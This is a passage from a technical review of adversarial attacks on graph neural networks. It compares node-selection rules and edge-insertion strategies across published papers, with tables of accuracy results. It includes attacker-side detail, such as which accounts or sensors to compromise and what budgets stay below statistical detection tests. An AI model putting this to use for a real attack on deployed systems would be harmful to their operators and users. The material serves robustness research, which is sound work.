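| Degree | 78.2 | 60.7 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 63.4 |
| Betweenness | 79.7 | 60.5 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 78.5 | 67.1 |
| PageRank | 79.4 | 71.6 | 70.1 | 61.5 | 80.3 | 71.3 |
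| Column sum (RWCS) | 79.5 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 60.8 | 79.8 | 70.7 |
| Corrected column sum (GC-RWCS) | 78.5 | 52.7 | 65.1 | 46.6 | 77.3 | 62.1 |

On Cora, altering 27 random nodes lowers JKNetConcat's accuracy by 17 points, and choosing the nodes by degree or betweenness lowers it by about 25. The GCN's accuracy falls by only 4 points with random nodes and 7 with nodes chosen by degree, probably in part because a change spreads two steps in the GCN rather than seven as in JKNetConcat.

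Altering high-degree nodes and altering high-betweenness nodes did similar damage. Over the 18 combinations of graph, model and cap, degree did more damage in 11 and betweenness in 7, and the gap exceeded two points only on Pubmed. The two rankings may well pick many of the same nodes, but Ma and colleagues do not report the overlap. Based on these results, an attacker has no reason to use betweenness, which takes much more computation than degree.

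The order was similar for a graph attention network (GAT), even though the random-walk argument does not hold for its learned weights. On Cora, Ma and colleagues lowered its accuracy from 87.8% to 72.9% by altering random nodes, to 66.5% by altering high-degree nodes and to 64.8% by altering high-betweenness nodes.

High-degree nodes, however, are harder to mislead when they are the targets. In the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, attacks on Cora misled nearly 90% of targets that had a single edge and almost none of those that had 14 or 15.

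### More loss without more mistakes

RWCS ("random walk column sum") ranks nodes by their total influence over all outputs, using four steps of the walk. It should have done best if the theory fully explained the results. To investigate why it didn't, Ma and colleagues (2020) gradually raised λ in an attack on the Citeseer GCN. The loss rose almost linearly, as their formula predicts, but accuracy soon stopped falling.

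An attack can increase the loss without reducing accuracy, because pushing a misclassified node's output further past the decision boundary adds to the loss but causes no new mistake. A rule that maximises total influence may therefore waste most of it on a few outputs.

Suppose two accounts have five edges each. The first account's neighbours have no other edges, while each of the second account's neighbours has ten edges in total. With one layer of averaging, the first account's column sum is 1/6 + 5/2 = 2.67 and the second's is 1/6 + 5/11 = 0.62, so the column-sum rule ranks the first well above the second. But a change at the first account can reach at most six outputs, however deep the model. A change at the second can reach 51 within two steps if its neighbours' other contacts are all different. If ε is large enough for a small share of it to flip a prediction, the second account is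 the better choice.

PageRank has the same bias, since each neighbour passes on its score divided by its degree. The degree cap probably makes this worse, because once the hubs are excluded, the highest scores are likely to belong to the centres of small, isolated clusters. No one has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results Ma and colleagues got when they tightened the cap from 10% to 30%. On Cora with JKNetConcat, accuracy rose only from 68.8% to 70.7% under random selection, but from 71.6% to 79.6% under PageRank.

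### Picking nodes that mislead different outputs

Ma and colleagues' explanation concerns the set of chosen nodes rather than single nodes. They argue that altering more nodes brings diminishing returns in the error rate because nearby nodes tend to cause errors in the same outputs. Mathematically, the error rate is "submodular", which means that adding a node to a set raises it by no more than adding the same node to a smaller subset would.

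They prove that the error rate is close to submodular under a strong condition. With a budget of r nodes, whenever a set of perturbed nodes misleads some outputs, more than r/(r + 1) of those outputs must each be ones that at least one node in the set could have misled alone. The threshold is over 96% with 27 nodes on Cora and over 99% with 197 on Pubmed. Few real attacks are likely to meet this condition, so the theorem is better read as motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

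The method, GC-RWCS (greedily corrected RWCS), works as follows.

1. For each output, list the 30 nodes with the most influence on it.
2. Score each permitted node by the number of lists it appears on, and pick the highest.
3. Remove from consideration the chosen node and its direct neighbours.
4. Delete the lists on which the chosen node appeared, since those outputs now count as misled, and score the remaining nodes again.

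The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out. Suppose the attack uses a two-layer model on the nine-node graph, with lists of four instead of 30 and a cap that rules out d and e. The outputs a, b, c and d then all have the list {a, b, c, d}, and e, f, g and h have {e, f, g, h}. If the procedure picks a first, it drops b and c as neighbours of a and deletes the left group's lists, so its second pick comes from f, g and h. The plain column sum would rate a and b as highly as this selection, because a, b, c, f, g and h all score 0.969.

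On Cora with JKNetConcat, the correction lowered accuracy to 52.7%, eight points below the best centrality measure. Ma and colleagues report that across all 18 combinations, the method reduced accuracy by 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as random selection did. It didn't always beat plain degree, which did very slightly better on the Cora GCN under the 10% cap and tied under the 30% cap. The method doesn't need the model's true depth, since varying the walk from three to seven steps typically changed accuracy by less than two points.

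### Thresholds and influence maximisation

The lists of 30 and the removal of neighbours are rules of thumb. Ma and colleagues (2021) derived a selection rule from the thresholds $\theta_j$, which the summed influence on a node j must exceed before the model misclassifies it. Choosing nodes to pass as many thresholds as possible resembles influence maximisation, a problem from the study of social networks in which people adopt a product once enough of their contacts have, and a marketer looks for the best few people to start with. The attack has no such chain reaction, because the random-walk influence already includes every route from a perturbed node to an output.

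The attacker doesn't know the thresholds and treats them as random. If $F_j$ is the probability that $\theta_j$ lies below a given value, the expected number of mistakes from perturbing the set S is

$$h(S) = \sum_j F_j\left( \sum_{i \in S} (M^L)_{ji} \right)$$

This is submodular if every $F_j$ is concave for positive values, which means that the probability density of each threshold never increases over those values. Greedy selection then always achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain in h. The thresholds don't have to be independent.

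To check the condition, Ma and colleagues trained 1,000 GCNs on Cora from different starting weights and plotted the thresholds of some randomly chosen nodes. For thresholds above zero, the density mostly decreased, as the condition requires. This is reasonable support, but h is only an expected value, and the actual number of mistakes could differ noticeably from it because neighbouring nodes have related thresholds.

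The rule needs a specific distribution. With thresholds spread uniformly up to a maximum a, each output contributes

$$\min\left( \sum_{i \in S} (M^L)_{ji},\; a \right)$$

apart from constants, and any influence beyond a is wasted. If a is very large nothing is ever wasted, and the rule becomes the plain column sum. Ma and colleagues set a = 0.01, so a perturbed node gets full credit for any output on which it has at least a 1% share.

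The value of a changes which node ranks first on the nine-node graph. With a = 0.01 and two layers, the bridge node x ranks first because it has more than a 1% share in all nine outputs, while d and e have that share in six and the others in five. Once a rises above about 0.11, d and e overtake x. A bridge node may therefore be a good target for a strong change but a bad one for a weak change, which could explain why betweenness did well in these experiments despite its poor column sums. In a related result, when Ma and colleagues varied the strength of ε, the plain column sum sometimes beat their own rule with a = 0.01 for very weak changes, notably on GCNs.

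They tested this uniform version, InfMax-Unif, and one with normally distributed thresholds, InfMax-Norm, on a GCN, a GAT and a JKNet, again with three graphs and two caps. Both versions did more damage than every baseline in 15 of the 18 combinations. The margin over GC-RWCS was usually a point or two and at most about five, so GC-RWCS had already achieved most of the improvement over degree.

Ma and colleagues also plotted the chosen nodes on a small artificial graph with four communities. GC-RWCS and the two new rules spread their picks more evenly over the communities than the other rules did. They had no information about the communities, and the spread came from penalising overlap. One small graph is weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense because nodes in the same community mostly influence each other.

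### Did the feature change give the attacker inside knowledge?

A reviewer of Ma and colleagues (2020) correctly objected that the attack was not truly black-box, because the attacker needed gradients to build the feature perturbation ε. The method used the victim model's own loss gradients, averaged over all nodes, to choose which 2% of features to change and in which direction. Ma and colleagues replied that this amounts to knowing which features matter and in which direction, as someone familiar with the task might.

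They then ran a test without gradients. They generated two graphs of 3,000 nodes with ten features each, computed the labels from known feature weights, and told the attacker only a couple of the heavily weighted features. Under the 10% cap, random selection lowered a GCN's accuracy on the first graph from 83.6% to 79.3%, degree to 77.9% and GC-RWCS to 74.0%. The ordering was less regular than on the citation graphs, because under a 20% cap betweenness did slightly less damage than random selection on both graphs, and degree only matched random selection on one of them.

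In their second paper, Ma and colleagues no longer used the victim model to compute ε. They trained 20 GCNs on different splits of the data, kept the features for which at least 80% of these models agreed on the direction, and used the same resulting ε against every victim, including the GAT and the JKNet. The results followed the same trend as in the original setup. This is a grey-box attack in Ngo and colleagues' terms, because the attacker still needs features and labels to train the 20 models.

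The objection matters less for the comparison with random selection, though. Random selection used the same ε, so inside knowledge raised the damage for every selection rule.

The size of the change is a more serious worry. The 2021 appendix gives λ as 10, while *GAIM* lists the features of all three citation graphs as binary. Adding 10 to a feature that should be 0 or 1 produces a value that no real document could have, and a simple range check would catch it. Changes this large also favour rules that reach many outputs over rules that concentrate influence.

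### Changes made to fit each node

The same reviewer suggested that more finely designed changes would do more harm than one constant vector. In the nine-node graph, for example, GC-RWCS picks a and f, one in each group. Lowering the feature at a by 5 causes the left group to be misclassified, but lowering it at f only pushes the right group further from the boundary, so altering f does no damage. If the attacker could lower the feature at a and raise it at f, all eight group members would be misclassified.

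*GAIM* (2024) allows exactly that. The attacker trains a simplified GCN without non-linear functions as a surrogate, which makes the effect of a feature change easy to calculate. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the weight with which node i's features enter the output at j, and $w_{dc}$ the surrogate's weight on feature d for class c. Changing feature d of node i by $\epsilon_d$ raises class c at j, relative to the class $\hat c$ that the model now predicts, by

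$$\alpha_{ij}\,(w_{dc} - w_{d\hat c})\,\epsilon_d$$

The best change moves each feature to its upper limit if the bracket is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative. The attacker keeps only the few features with the largest effect, and if their total effect exceeds the lead of $\hat c$, node i can mislead j. Node i's score is the number of surrounding nodes it can push towards the same wrong class. The attacker combines the most common feature changes into a single change for i. Nodes counted for one choice don't count again for the next. Feature values stay in their permitted range, so binary features remain binary.

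With the same 1% budget and 10% cap, this did more damage than every other rule in eight of nine tests on the citation graphs. The exception was the GAT on Cora, where InfMax-Unif did much more damage. The table compares the 2021 and 2024 papers' results for JKNetMaxpool, a version of JKNet that keeps the largest value across its layers.

| Selection rule | Cora, Ma and colleagues (2021) | Cora, *GAIM* | Pubmed, Ma and colleagues (2021) | Pubmed, *GAIM* |
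|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.9 | 88.0 | 85.7 | 86.1 |
| Random | 70.5 | 79.5 | 74.7 | 79.1 |
| Degree | 63.9 | 72.3 | 61.2 | 66.1 |
| Betweenness | 65.2 | 80.4 | 66.9 | 74.6 |
| PageRank | 71.6 | 79.1 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| GC-RWCS | 57.6 | 80.0 | 56.7 | 83.8 |
| InfMax-Unif | 56.5 | 79.9 | 55.6 | 83.9 |
| Tailored changes | – | 64.6 | – | 52.4 |

In the rerun, GC-RWCS and InfMax-Unif each did worse than random selection in five of the nine tests, contradicting their earlier results. The JKNet had seven layers in 2021 and two in 2024, but depth can't be the whole reason, because the GAT had two layers in both papers and on Pubmed GC-RWCS still went from 17 points better than random selection to 13 points worse. *GAIM* does not explain the reversal. Plain degree is the only rule in the table with a consistent record, as it also beat random selection in all nine of the rerun's tests.

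An ablation, which removes one component at a time, separates the effect of choosing nodes from the effect of tailoring the changes. On the Cora GCN, applying one constant change to the chosen nodes lowered accuracy to 77.7%, compared with 82.6% for random nodes and 80.0% for high-degree nodes. Tailoring the changes lowered it further to 67.4%, so more than half of the total damage came from this tailoring rather than from the choice of nodes. No test applied tailored changes to nodes chosen by degree or at random, so it is unknown how much node selection still matters once the changes are tailored.

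Choosing nodes by degree also makes very little difference on a large, dense graph. On Reddit, which has 232,965 nodes, the GCN's accuracy was 94.1% without an attack. With a budget of 0.1% of the nodes, it was 93.8% when the attack altered random nodes and 93.7% when it altered high-degree nodes. Tailored changes lowered it to 73.1%, although these could move a feature anywhere between the smallest and largest values in the whole dataset.

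### Attacks without a cap, and attacks on sensors

*Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) drops the cap, targets the nodes with the highest degree, and gives the attacker full access to the model. The attacker repeatedly shifts these nodes' feature vectors in the direction that raises the loss, then trims the shift to an allowed size. The paper doesn't test the attack on random nodes, so it can't support its premise that hubs matter most. Its results are also hard to rely on, because two tables give different accuracies after the attack, 76.1% and 1.0%, for what appears to be the same setting on Cora.

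Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, present an attack on models that monitor sensors in places such as water plants and raise an alarm when readings look wrong. The target sensor is well guarded, so the attacker alters readings at up to B others. To choose them, the attacker uses an explanation method on a surrogate model to find the edges that matter most for the target's prediction. If these edges touch more than B nodes, the attacker keeps those with the highest eigenvector centrality, a score proportional to the sum of a node's neighbours' scores.

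On 41 air-quality sensors, they swapped in other centralities for this last step and measured how often the model still judged the target correctly.

| Centrality used to trim the list | B = 3 | B = 4 | B = 5 | B = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector | 0.303 | 0.301 | 0.263 | 0.201 |
| Degree | 0.396 | 0.304 | 0.284 | 0.240 |
| Betweenness | 0.363 | 0.324 | 0.301 | 0.252 |

Eigenvector centrality came first at every budget, but its lead over degree was small except at B = 3. Elsewhere in the paper, the same attack with the same settings gave 0.303 at B = 5 and 0.254 at B = 6, which differ from the results here by more than that lead. The choice of centrality also had little room to affect the results, because the method keeps only B − 1 edges. At B = 5, the attacker chooses five sensors from at most eight.

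The explanation step mattered far more than the centrality step. With eigenvector centrality alone, the model's output for the target was correct 45% of the time at B = 3, against 30% with both steps. This makes sense for a single target, since a node can be central to the network but have almost no influence on that one output. The comparison with random sensors is less informative, because the random attack also replaced readings with random values, while the full attack computed the most harmful ones.

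### Which accounts can an attacker actually reach?

The degree cap is a crude model of access because it treats every node below it as equally easy to seize and every node above it as off limits. Real accounts vary in how easy they are to seize for reasons that have little to do with degree, such as weak passwords or careless owners. Another reviewer of Ma and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the paper never discusses how the set of reachable nodes is determined. The experiments let the attacker pick the best 1% from around nine-tenths of the graph, or around seven-tenths under the stricter cap. An attacker who already holds 50 compromised accounts and must choose 27 of them has much less room to improve on random selection, so the published gains are probably close to the most that such an attacker could expect.

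Xaviar and Ardakanian concede a similar point about their own attack, which assumes that every sensor except the target costs the same to compromise. They suggest weighing each sensor's influence against its cost, giving unreachable sensors an infinite cost. The degree cap is a special case, with a cost of one below the cap and infinity above it. None of these papers tests graded costs. If cost rises with degree, as the celebrity example implies, the attacker should compare damage per unit of cost, and the advantage of high-degree nodes could shrink or disappear.

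Other attackers avoid the problem by leaving existing accounts alone. In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, the attacker creates a single fake node, gives it whatever features the budget allows and links it to real nodes. The attacker then only has to decide which nodes to link to, not whose features to change.

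## Should added edges join high-degree or low-degree nodes?

An attacker who changes features does better at high-degree nodes, but most of the evidence suggests that one who adds edges does better joining low-degree nodes. A new edge carries more weight at a node with few neighbours, and on static graphs, edges between low-degree nodes lower a GCN's accuracy more than random edges do. The difference is only about two percentage points on most of the graphs tested, though, and at least one kind of model is easier to attack through high-degree nodes.

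### Linking the least central nodes

Hussain and colleagues found that adding edges between low-degree nodes did the most damage to a GCN, and adding edges between high-degree nodes did the least. They sorted the nodes of each graph into ten equal groups by degree. For every pair of groups, they added edges between random members of the two groups, always 5% of the number already present, and trained a GCN on the result. They did this on four citation graphs (Citeseer, Cora, Cora-ML and Pubmed) and on Polblogs, a graph of links between political blogs.

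A second experiment joined random nodes to others that were nearby, far away or somewhere in between. The long-distance edges did more damage. This makes sense under homophily, because nodes that are far apart are less likely to share a label.

Their attack, Structack, combines the two findings. With a budget of k edges, it works as follows.

1. Score every node by some measure of centrality and select the 2k nodes with the lowest scores.
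2. Put the k lowest in one set and the other k in a second set.
3. Measure the similarity of every pair that has one node in each set.
4. Match the two sets one to one so that the total similarity is as small as possible, and add an edge between each matched pair.

The last step uses the Hungarian algorithm, which solves matching problems exactly in time that grows as k³. For centrality, Hussain and colleagues tried degree, betweenness, PageRank, eigenvector centrality and closeness, which is high for nodes at a short average distance from all others. For similarity, they tried distance, the density of edges between the two nodes' communities, and Katz similarity, which counts the routes between two nodes and gives long routes less weight. With random selection and random matching as controls, there are 6 × 4 = 24 combinations.

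The choice of centrality can matter a lot on a small graph. In the nine-node graph, Structack would select x first if it used degree and last if it used betweenness. The two rankings probably agree more on large sparse graphs, where many nodes have a single edge and therefore have both the lowest possible degree and betweenness 0.

The table gives the GCN's accuracy in percent at a budget of 5% of the edges, averaged over five splits of the data and five sets of starting weights. Metattack and PGD are optimised attacks that also use features and labels. Metattack calculates how each edge change would affect the model through its training, and PGD adjusts many edge changes at once by following the gradient of the loss.

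| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Random nodes, random matching | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| Low degree, random matching | 71.9 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Random nodes, Katz matching | 73.0 | 80.3 | 82.1 | 80.1 | 85.6 |
| Low degree, Katz matching | 71.3 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 76.3 | 84.3 |
| Low betweenness, Katz matching | 71.8 | 78.8 | 80.3 | 76.4 | 84.4 |
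| Best of the 24 combinations | 71.3 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 84.1 |
| Metattack | 69.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 | – |
| PGD | 63.8 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 83.3 | 82.6 |

On Cora, random edges lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and the best version of Structack lowered it by 5.0. The ratio is similar on Cora-ML and Polblogs and higher on Pubmed, where the losses are 0.6 and 2.4 points. On Citeseer, random edges slightly raised accuracy, and the best version of Structack lowered it by only 0.6 points, less than the usual variation between runs. PGD lowered it by 8 points on the same graph, so Citeseer isn't robust in general, but an attacker needs more than the list of edges to attack it effectively.

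Picking the best of 24 combinations after seeing the results makes Structack look better than it is, but only slightly, because the seven best combinations did not differ significantly from one another and each did significantly better than random edges.

Selecting low-degree nodes and matching dissimilar ones reinforce each other. On Cora, low-degree selection alone gains 0.9 points over random edges, Katz matching alone gains 0.3, and the two together gain 1.6. Hussain and colleagues conclude that selection matters more than matching, which fits the citation graphs but not Polblogs, where selection alone gains about 1 point and matching alone more than 3. The budget may explain the difference. Polblogs is dense, so 5% of its edges is 835, and adding that many edges without reusing a node would take 1,670 nodes. The graph has only 1,222, so some nodes must be reused, and the ranking can't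 be very selective because it ends up using nearly every node.

### What it costs to compute betweenness

Hussain and colleagues needed 3 seconds to rank Pubmed's 19,717 nodes by degree, 21 seconds by PageRank and 325 minutes by betweenness. The extra time for betweenness did not strengthen the attack. With Katz matching, accuracy was 84.4% after the betweenness version and 84.3% after the degree version.

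The exact method's running time is proportional to the number of nodes times the number of edges, which is about 870 million for Pubmed. The 325-minute run therefore completed roughly 45,000 steps per second. Compiled code can run much faster, so the time partly reflects the implementation. With a faster program, a graph with ten times as many nodes and edges would still take about a hundred times as long.

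Sampling shortens the computation by searching from only some of the nodes. The attacker picks s of the n nodes at random, adds up the credits each node receives from those searches, multiplies the sum by n/s and halves the result. With 200 starting nodes on Pubmed, the running time would fall from 325 minutes to about three.

The estimate is correct on average, but any one sample can put the nodes in the wrong order. Suppose the attacker searches the nine-node graph from a and b only. Each search counts 5 destinations for d, 4 for x and 3 for e. After scaling by 9/2 and halving, the estimates are 22.5 for d, 18 for x and 13.5 for e. The true values are 15, 16 and 15, so the sample wrongly puts d ahead of x. The other six nodes correctly get 0. Sampling is therefore good at separating central nodes from peripheral ones but poor at ordering nodes with similar scores.

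Structack uses only the bottom of the betweenness ranking. Estimating betweenness by sampling will often miss the few shortest paths that run through a peripheral node, so many nodes with small positive scores will get an estimated score of 0, and the attacker must break the ties another way, such as by degree. Since exact betweenness did no better than degree in this attack, there is little reason to estimate it.

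Structack runs much faster than optimised attacks. On Pubmed it took under two minutes with degree and community matching, and 98 minutes with degree and Katz matching, which also needed about 14 GB of memory. PGD took 26 hours, and Metattack did not finish in three weeks.

### How easily a defender could notice

Structack raises the degree of many peripheral nodes, which changes the graph's statistics. Hussain and colleagues measured this change with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. They compared the nodes' degrees and clustering coefficients separately before and after each attack. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. They looked for the largest budget at which neither test found a significant difference.

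On Cora, that budget was 0.75% of the edges when they selected nodes by degree, 1% by betweenness and 2.5% at random. On Pubmed, it was 0.3% for degree and betweenness and 0.5% for random selection. PGD remained undetected on Cora up to a budget of 7.5%.

The limits for selection by degree follow almost entirely from the arithmetic of the test. For two samples of n nodes each, it reports a difference when the shares of nodes at or below some degree differ by more than about

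$$1.36\sqrt{2/n}$$

On Cora this is 3.9% of the nodes, or 96 nodes. If the selected nodes all have the same low degree, each new edge raises the degree of two of them by one, so about 48 edges, or 0.94% of Cora's edges, are enough to trigger the test. Hussain and colleagues tested budgets of 0.75% and 1%, and only the smaller one passed. The same calculation gives 1.2% for Citeseer, 0.64% for Cora-ML, 0.20% for Polblogs and 0.30% for Pubmed. In each case the reported limit is the largest budget they tried below the calculated value.

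Random edges are harder to spot because they affect nodes of many different degrees. Selecting nodes by closeness or eigenvector centrality was as hard to notice as adding random edges on Cora, but with Katz matching it left accuracy at 79.6% and 79.9%, only about a point lower than random edges did. The accuracies in the table all come from a 5% budget, at which the test would flag every version of Structack on all five graphs. A 0.75% budget on Cora is 38 edges, and Hussain and colleagues give no accuracy for an attack that small.

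The test needs a clean copy of the graph, which a defender may not have. Hussain and colleagues also point out that a real network keeps gaining and losing edges, so its statistics would shift even without an attack.

Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepInsight*, looked for signs of attack at individual nodes instead. They trained a classifier to distinguish successfully attacked nodes from untouched ones using 17 structural properties. With only the four most informative properties, it identified targets of Zügner and colleagues' Nettack with 81% to 91% accuracy and targets of Metattack with 91% to 97%, depending on the graph. On the citation graphs, the most informative property for both attacks was the target's own betweenness.

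An edge between distant nodes creates a shortcut, which is why betweenness reveals the attack. In the nine-node graph, adding an edge from a to f raises the degree of a from 3 to 4 and its betweenness from 0 to 9. An attacker may therefore have more reason to monitor betweenness to avoid detection than to use it to choose nodes. The classifier was trained on examples of the same attacks it must detect, including only successful ones, so it would probably do worse against an unfamiliar attack.

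### Which nodes optimised attacks select

An attack that searches for the most harmful edges has no explicit instruction to prefer any degree, so its choices offer a check on Structack's rule. Zhu and colleagues expanded the formula that Nettack maximises. It uses a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function as a surrogate, and for a target node t the advantage of a wrong class y over the original class is

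$$\sum_j \frac{c_{jy} - c_{j,\text{old}}}{\sqrt{d_t\, d_j}} \sum_{k} \frac{1}{d_k}$$

Here $c_{jy}$ is the score that node j's features alone give to class y, the degrees include the self-loop, and k runs over t, j and their shared neighbours. A new neighbour contributes more if it has few edges and if it shares neighbours with the target, particularly if those shared neighbours also have few edges.

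Their measurements agree with the formula. Successful Nettack attacks on the citation graphs lowered the average degree of the targets' neighbours. On Polblogs, where low-degree nodes are scarce, the attack relied more on shared neighbours, and the target's clustering coefficient changed the most.

The evidence on Metattack is less clear. According to Zhu and colleagues, its designers found no significant difference between the inserted and original edges in node degree, edge betweenness or path length. Hussain and colleagues, citing the same work, report that the inserted edges tended slightly to join nodes with low degree and long paths between them. In their own tests, Zhu and colleagues found that Metattack altered almost the same properties as Nettack, and by larger amounts.

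Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, turned the preference into a score. The "noise" of a new edge from a given target u to a node v is

$$\frac{\text{dissimilarity of } u \text{ and } v}{\sqrt{d_v + 2}}$$

The denominator is the part of the GCN's edge weight that depends on v. The dissimilarity compares the class probabilities that a surrogate GCN predicts for the two nodes. A node with 10 edges must be twice as dissimilar to the target as a node with 1 edge to get the same score.

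In the main attack, the attacker may add as many edges as the target already has. The attacker shortlists the candidates with the most noise, five for each edge in the budget, and repeatedly adds the edge that most lowers the surrogate's confidence in the correct class. This misled a GCN on 93.6% of Cora targets, compared with 90.4% for Nettack. The chosen neighbours had an average degree of 1.66 on Cora, 1.60 on Citeseer and 1.15 on Pubmed, compared with whole-graph averages of 4.08, 3.48 and 4.50.

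The shortlist already favours low-degree nodes, which partly explains those low degrees. The success rate is better evidence. For a target with four edges, the shortlist holds 20 of Cora's 2,485 nodes, while Nettack considers nearly all of them. If many of the best neighbours had high degrees, such a short list should do clearly worse than Nettack. Nettack also has to keep its changes inconspicuous, which gives Fang and colleagues some advantage. But degree and dissimilarity alone aren't enough. When the attacker simply added the edges with the most noise, the success rate on Cora fell to 74.7%.

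An attacker can use more detailed descriptions of a node's surroundings than its degree. GOttack, by Alom and colleagues (2025), relies on what Fang and colleagues call the graph orbit vector of each node. An orbit is a position within a small subgraph, such as the end or the middle of a three-node path or a corner of a triangle, and the vector counts how often a node holds each position. In the nine-node graph, x is at the end of six three-node paths, in the middle of one and in no triangles. Node a is at the end of one path, in the middle of none and in three triangles. The two nodes differ much more in these counts than in degree, which is 2 for x and 3 for a. Ngo and colleagues include GOttack in their benchmark alongside Nettack, and Alom and Ngo worked on both GOttack and the benchmark.

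### Models without the low-degree preference

All of these attacks plan their changes on a GCN or a simplified version of one, which gives more weight to low-degree neighbours. Because the attacks share this model of the victim, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Hussain and colleagues derive their rule only for the GCN's symmetric normalisation and suggest that other normalisation schemes might need different strategies.

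Plain averaging does not weight a new neighbour by its degree, but it would probably not reverse Structack's rule. An edge passes information in both directions, and each node's own degree still affects the weight it gives the other. The table adds the weights of one new edge in both directions for a single layer.

| Degrees of the two ends before the attack | Averaging | Symmetric normalisation |
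|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 and 50 | 0.353 | 0.160 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Joining two low-degree nodes is best under both normalisation schemes, which differ only when the two nodes have unequal degrees. The choice of scheme therefore matters most in a targeted attack, where one end of the added edge is fixed and the attacker chooses only the other.

Attacks on a GAT partly test how much the low-degree rule depends on the GCN's weights. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, switching the target from a GCN to a GAT cut the success rate of the noise score alone from 74.7% to 46.3% on Cora and from 90.7% to 74.3% on Pubmed. Nettack's success rate fell less on both graphs. On Citeseer, Nettack's fell by 18 points and the noise score's by 2. Attention can also reduce the weight of dissimilar neighbours, so these results do not isolate the effect of degree.

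Targeting hubs works much better against SVD-GCN, a model designed to resist attacks. Before making predictions, SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only the patterns of connection with the largest singular values, typically the top 50. A hub with 50 leaves produces a singular value of √50, or about 7.1, while two nodes linked only to each other produce 1. The approximation therefore tends to keep a new edge between hubs and erase one between peripheral nodes.

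Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, designed separate attacks for seven defences, with full knowledge of each model. When they attacked the whole test set, the nodes on the altered edges usually had below-average degrees, but the strongest attacks against SVD-GCN joined nodes with very high degree and closeness. With a budget of 2% of the edges, these attacks lowered its accuracy on a version of Cora to below 24%. SVD-GCN's designers had noticed that Nettack mostly affects the graph's weak patterns and had built the model to remove them, so attacks that joined different nodes got around it.

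The low-degree pattern is also missing from attacks on DeepWalk, a method that gives nodes similar vectors if they often appear close together on random walks. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, compared an optimised attack with three simple ones: changing random edges, removing edges according to their eigenvector centrality, and picking the node pairs with the highest total degree. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) also uses the high-degree rule as a baseline, which suggests that researchers then saw hubs as natural targets.

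Of the three simple attacks, the high-degree rule raised DeepWalk's training loss the most, but it wasn't the most harmful to node classification. The optimised attack clearly did more damage there than any of the three. Bojchevski and Günnemann examined the 1,000 edges that the optimised attack ranked highest on Cora and found that they joined nodes of low, medium and high degree. Edge centrality didn't distinguish these edges from the others either. They conclude that simple measures of importance can't identify the harmful edges. This is strong evidence against a universal degree rule, though DeepWalk is not a GNN, and their attack aims to damage the vectors in general rather than any particular prediction.

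High-degree targets seem to be harder to mislead mainly because they need more changes. Bojchevski and Günnemann gave each target a budget of its degree plus three changes, and their simple attacks still never misled the highest-degree targets. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead set the budget in proportion to the target's degree and found no such difference. When the budget equaled the degree, a target with five edges was as likely to be misled as a target with one.

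### Attacking through a few controlled accounts

Edge budgets also leave out the number of accounts an attacker must control. To add an edge in a social network, an attacker usually has to control one of the two accounts it joins. Structack adds 253 edges to Cora and uses different nodes for each, so the attacker needs at least 253 accounts, or a tenth of the graph. Attacks that tailor their edges to each target also need many accounts. *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Zang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports 1,406 for one such method on Cora.

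The paper's own attack finds a fixed set of about eight "anchor nodes" that can mislead almost any target. The attacker reverses the target's link to each anchor, adding the edge if it is missing and deleting it if it exists.

To find the anchors, Zang and colleagues give every node a number between 0 and 1, starting at 0, for how strongly it acts as an anchor. They go through the training nodes one at a time. For each one that the current anchors don't mislead, they compute the smallest change to the numbers that would mislead it, add that change, and shrink the numbers if their overall size exceeds a limit. After each pass, they keep the nodes with numbers above 0.5 as anchors, and they stop once these mislead 90% of the training nodes. The table gives the share of targets misled when the attacked model is a GCN, averaged over ten runs.

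| Choice of anchors | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 22.0% | 26.6% | 17.6% |
| Random nodes from the top 10% by degree | 26.7% | 51.7% | 17.3% |
| Random nodes from a single class | 62.6% | 54.5% | 32.5% |
| The single class's most confidently classified nodes | 79.6% | 73.5% | 36.1% |
| Optimised anchors | 84.2% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| Average number of optimised anchors | 7.9 | 7.7 | 26.6 |

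High-degree anchors did almost twice as well as random ones on Citeseer, and were never worse by more than a fraction of a point on any other graph. The GCN's normalisation gives no reason to expect this, since it reduces the weight of edges to hubs. This may be because a hub's first-layer vector averages the features of many neighbours, which under homophily makes it a more reliable signal of its class than the vector of a node with one or two neighbours. Zang and colleagues didn't test the lowest-degree nodes as anchors, so their results do not show which extreme is better.

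The anchors' class matters more than their degree. On Cora, taking all anchors from one class raises attack success by 41 points over random anchors, while taking them from the top 10% by degree raises it by 5. Almost all optimised anchors share a class, and 99.9% of the misled targets are misclassified into it. With eight anchors and an average degree of about four, the anchors usually outnumber the target's real neighbours. Adding more random anchors doesn't help. Even with hundreds of them, success on Cora stayed below 40%.

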